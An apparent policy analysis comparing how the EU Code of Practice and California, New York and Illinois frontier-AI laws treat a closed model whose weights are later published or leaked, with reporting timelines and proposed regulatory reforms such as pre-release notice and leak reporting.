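Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code launches a model through an API on 1 February 2027. The model exceeds every threshold, and the developer assesses it as closed. The developer publishes the same weights on 13 April, 71 days later.

| Rules | By launch on 1 February | By the opening on 13 April | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Safety framework, full risk assessment, Model Report, security for the weights | New risk assessment and updated report, on the better reading | Share the update within five business days of confirming it; continue monitoring; no duty to secure these weights |
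| California | Safety framework, transparency report | Nothing new, unless the framework promises it | Follow the framework and review it yearly |
| New York | The same, and a disclosure statement | The same as California | The same as California |
| Illinois | Transparency report, disclosure statement | Nothing new | Framework and yearly outside audit from January 2028 |

The disclosure statements mainly identify the company, its owners and its contacts. The listed contents do not include whether a model's weights are public.

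The start dates in the Illinois Act are slightly uncertain. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many duties begin only in 2028. The Act sets a 2028 date for frameworks and audits but no separate date for transparency and incident reports, so these seem to apply from January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), however, could mean that all these duties start in 2028.

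In the EU, the developer could confirm its updated report on Monday 12 April and publish the weights the next day. It would not have to give the AI Office the report until 19 April. By then it would be too late to correct a serious mistake in this release.

In the three states, the developer's public risk summary could still describe an API-only model on 13 April, and the developer would not have to correct it. Anyone deciding whether to download or host the weights would have to know that the summary was out of date.

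### The same model leaked on day 7

If someone posts the weights online on 8 February and the developer finds out the same day, its first report under the EU Code is due by 13 February. The developer must also update its Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time" and share the update within five business days of confirming it. It can treat the incident as resolved once it has taken corrective measures, even if the file is still circulating. By the Code's wording, the duty to secure these weights ends as soon as the public can download them, whoever put them online.

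In the three states, the leak alone does not require a report. The developer has not deployed anything new, so it does not have to publish a transparency report either. A state could still penalise the developer if the leak showed that it had not followed the security practices in its framework.

If someone later used the leaked model to injure a person, and the developer learned of this on 20 May, it would have to report by 23 May in New York and Illinois, 104 days after the leak, and by 4 June in California, 116 days after. The EU deadline would be five days after the leak. By the state deadlines, thousands of people might have the weights, so those reports would be much less useful than an early warning.

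### How the rules could change

Regulators could require developers to assess every model as if its weights were public, by running a worst-case test before launch like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. The Code already requires part of this. The Model Report must compare the risks when protections are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out, using methods at least as good as those of likely misusers.

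A model could fail such a test and still be safe enough behind an API, which was roughly Meta's judgement of Muse Spark 1.1. Banning such models would deny people a useful service because of an open release that, as with GPT-3, might never happen. Rules should therefore require the test but allow closed release even if the model fails. If the weights then leaked on day 7, the regulator would already know roughly how dangerous they were. The developer would have to repeat the test before a planned open release, because attackers' methods improve.

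A second option is to let developers count server-side protections only to the extent that they can show the weights will stay on their servers. Whether they can show this depends partly on how many people hold the weights. Two US senators asked Meta for that number after the LLaMA leak. The Code requires signatories to keep an internal register of every device and location that stores the weights, so an auditor could check the number of copies. Under this option, a developer that gave the weights to 4,000 researchers through a gated release could count almost none of its server-side protections.

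But if OpenAI and Anthropic are only at or just below RAND's level 3, as the *Financial Times* reported, no developer can promise that a determined state won't steal its weights. A strict rule would then treat every closed model as open, and developers would have less reason to improve their security. Regulators could avoid this by judging safeguards separately against each kind of attacker. A developer at level 3 could then count its monitoring as protection against amateurs and most criminals, but not against a hostile state. Outside experts with access to confidential systems would need to check these claims, and the audits that Illinois requires from 2028 could include that work.

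Requiring developers to give notice before opening weights would be simpler. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, so four weeks would be a reasonable minimum. Meta gave more notice than that for Muse Spark Open, and Musk gave much less for Grok-1.

Notice before a release is useful even if the regulator has no power to stop it, though its effect might be limited. Outside experts could test the model while the developer could still change it, and software companies could use the hosted version to find and fix flaws. Notice would not help with leaks. Giving the regulator power to stop a release would turn the rule into a licence to publish, which could burden researchers and might conflict with free-speech protections in the United States. Limiting the rule to models above the existing thresholds would spare most researchers. New York's new office may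 consider additional reporting requirements, so it might be able to introduce a notice requirement without new legislation, although a developer could challenge that in court.

For leaks, the obvious change is to require a report even when no one has been hurt. The main difficulty is that "unauthorized access" could include an employee opening the wrong folder, and a regulator with hundreds of trivial reports might miss the important one. States could limit the duty to cases in which someone has, or probably has, copied the weights out of the developer's control. Each report would also describe a weakness that other attackers could use, but states already exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a developer could report a theft without publishing the details.
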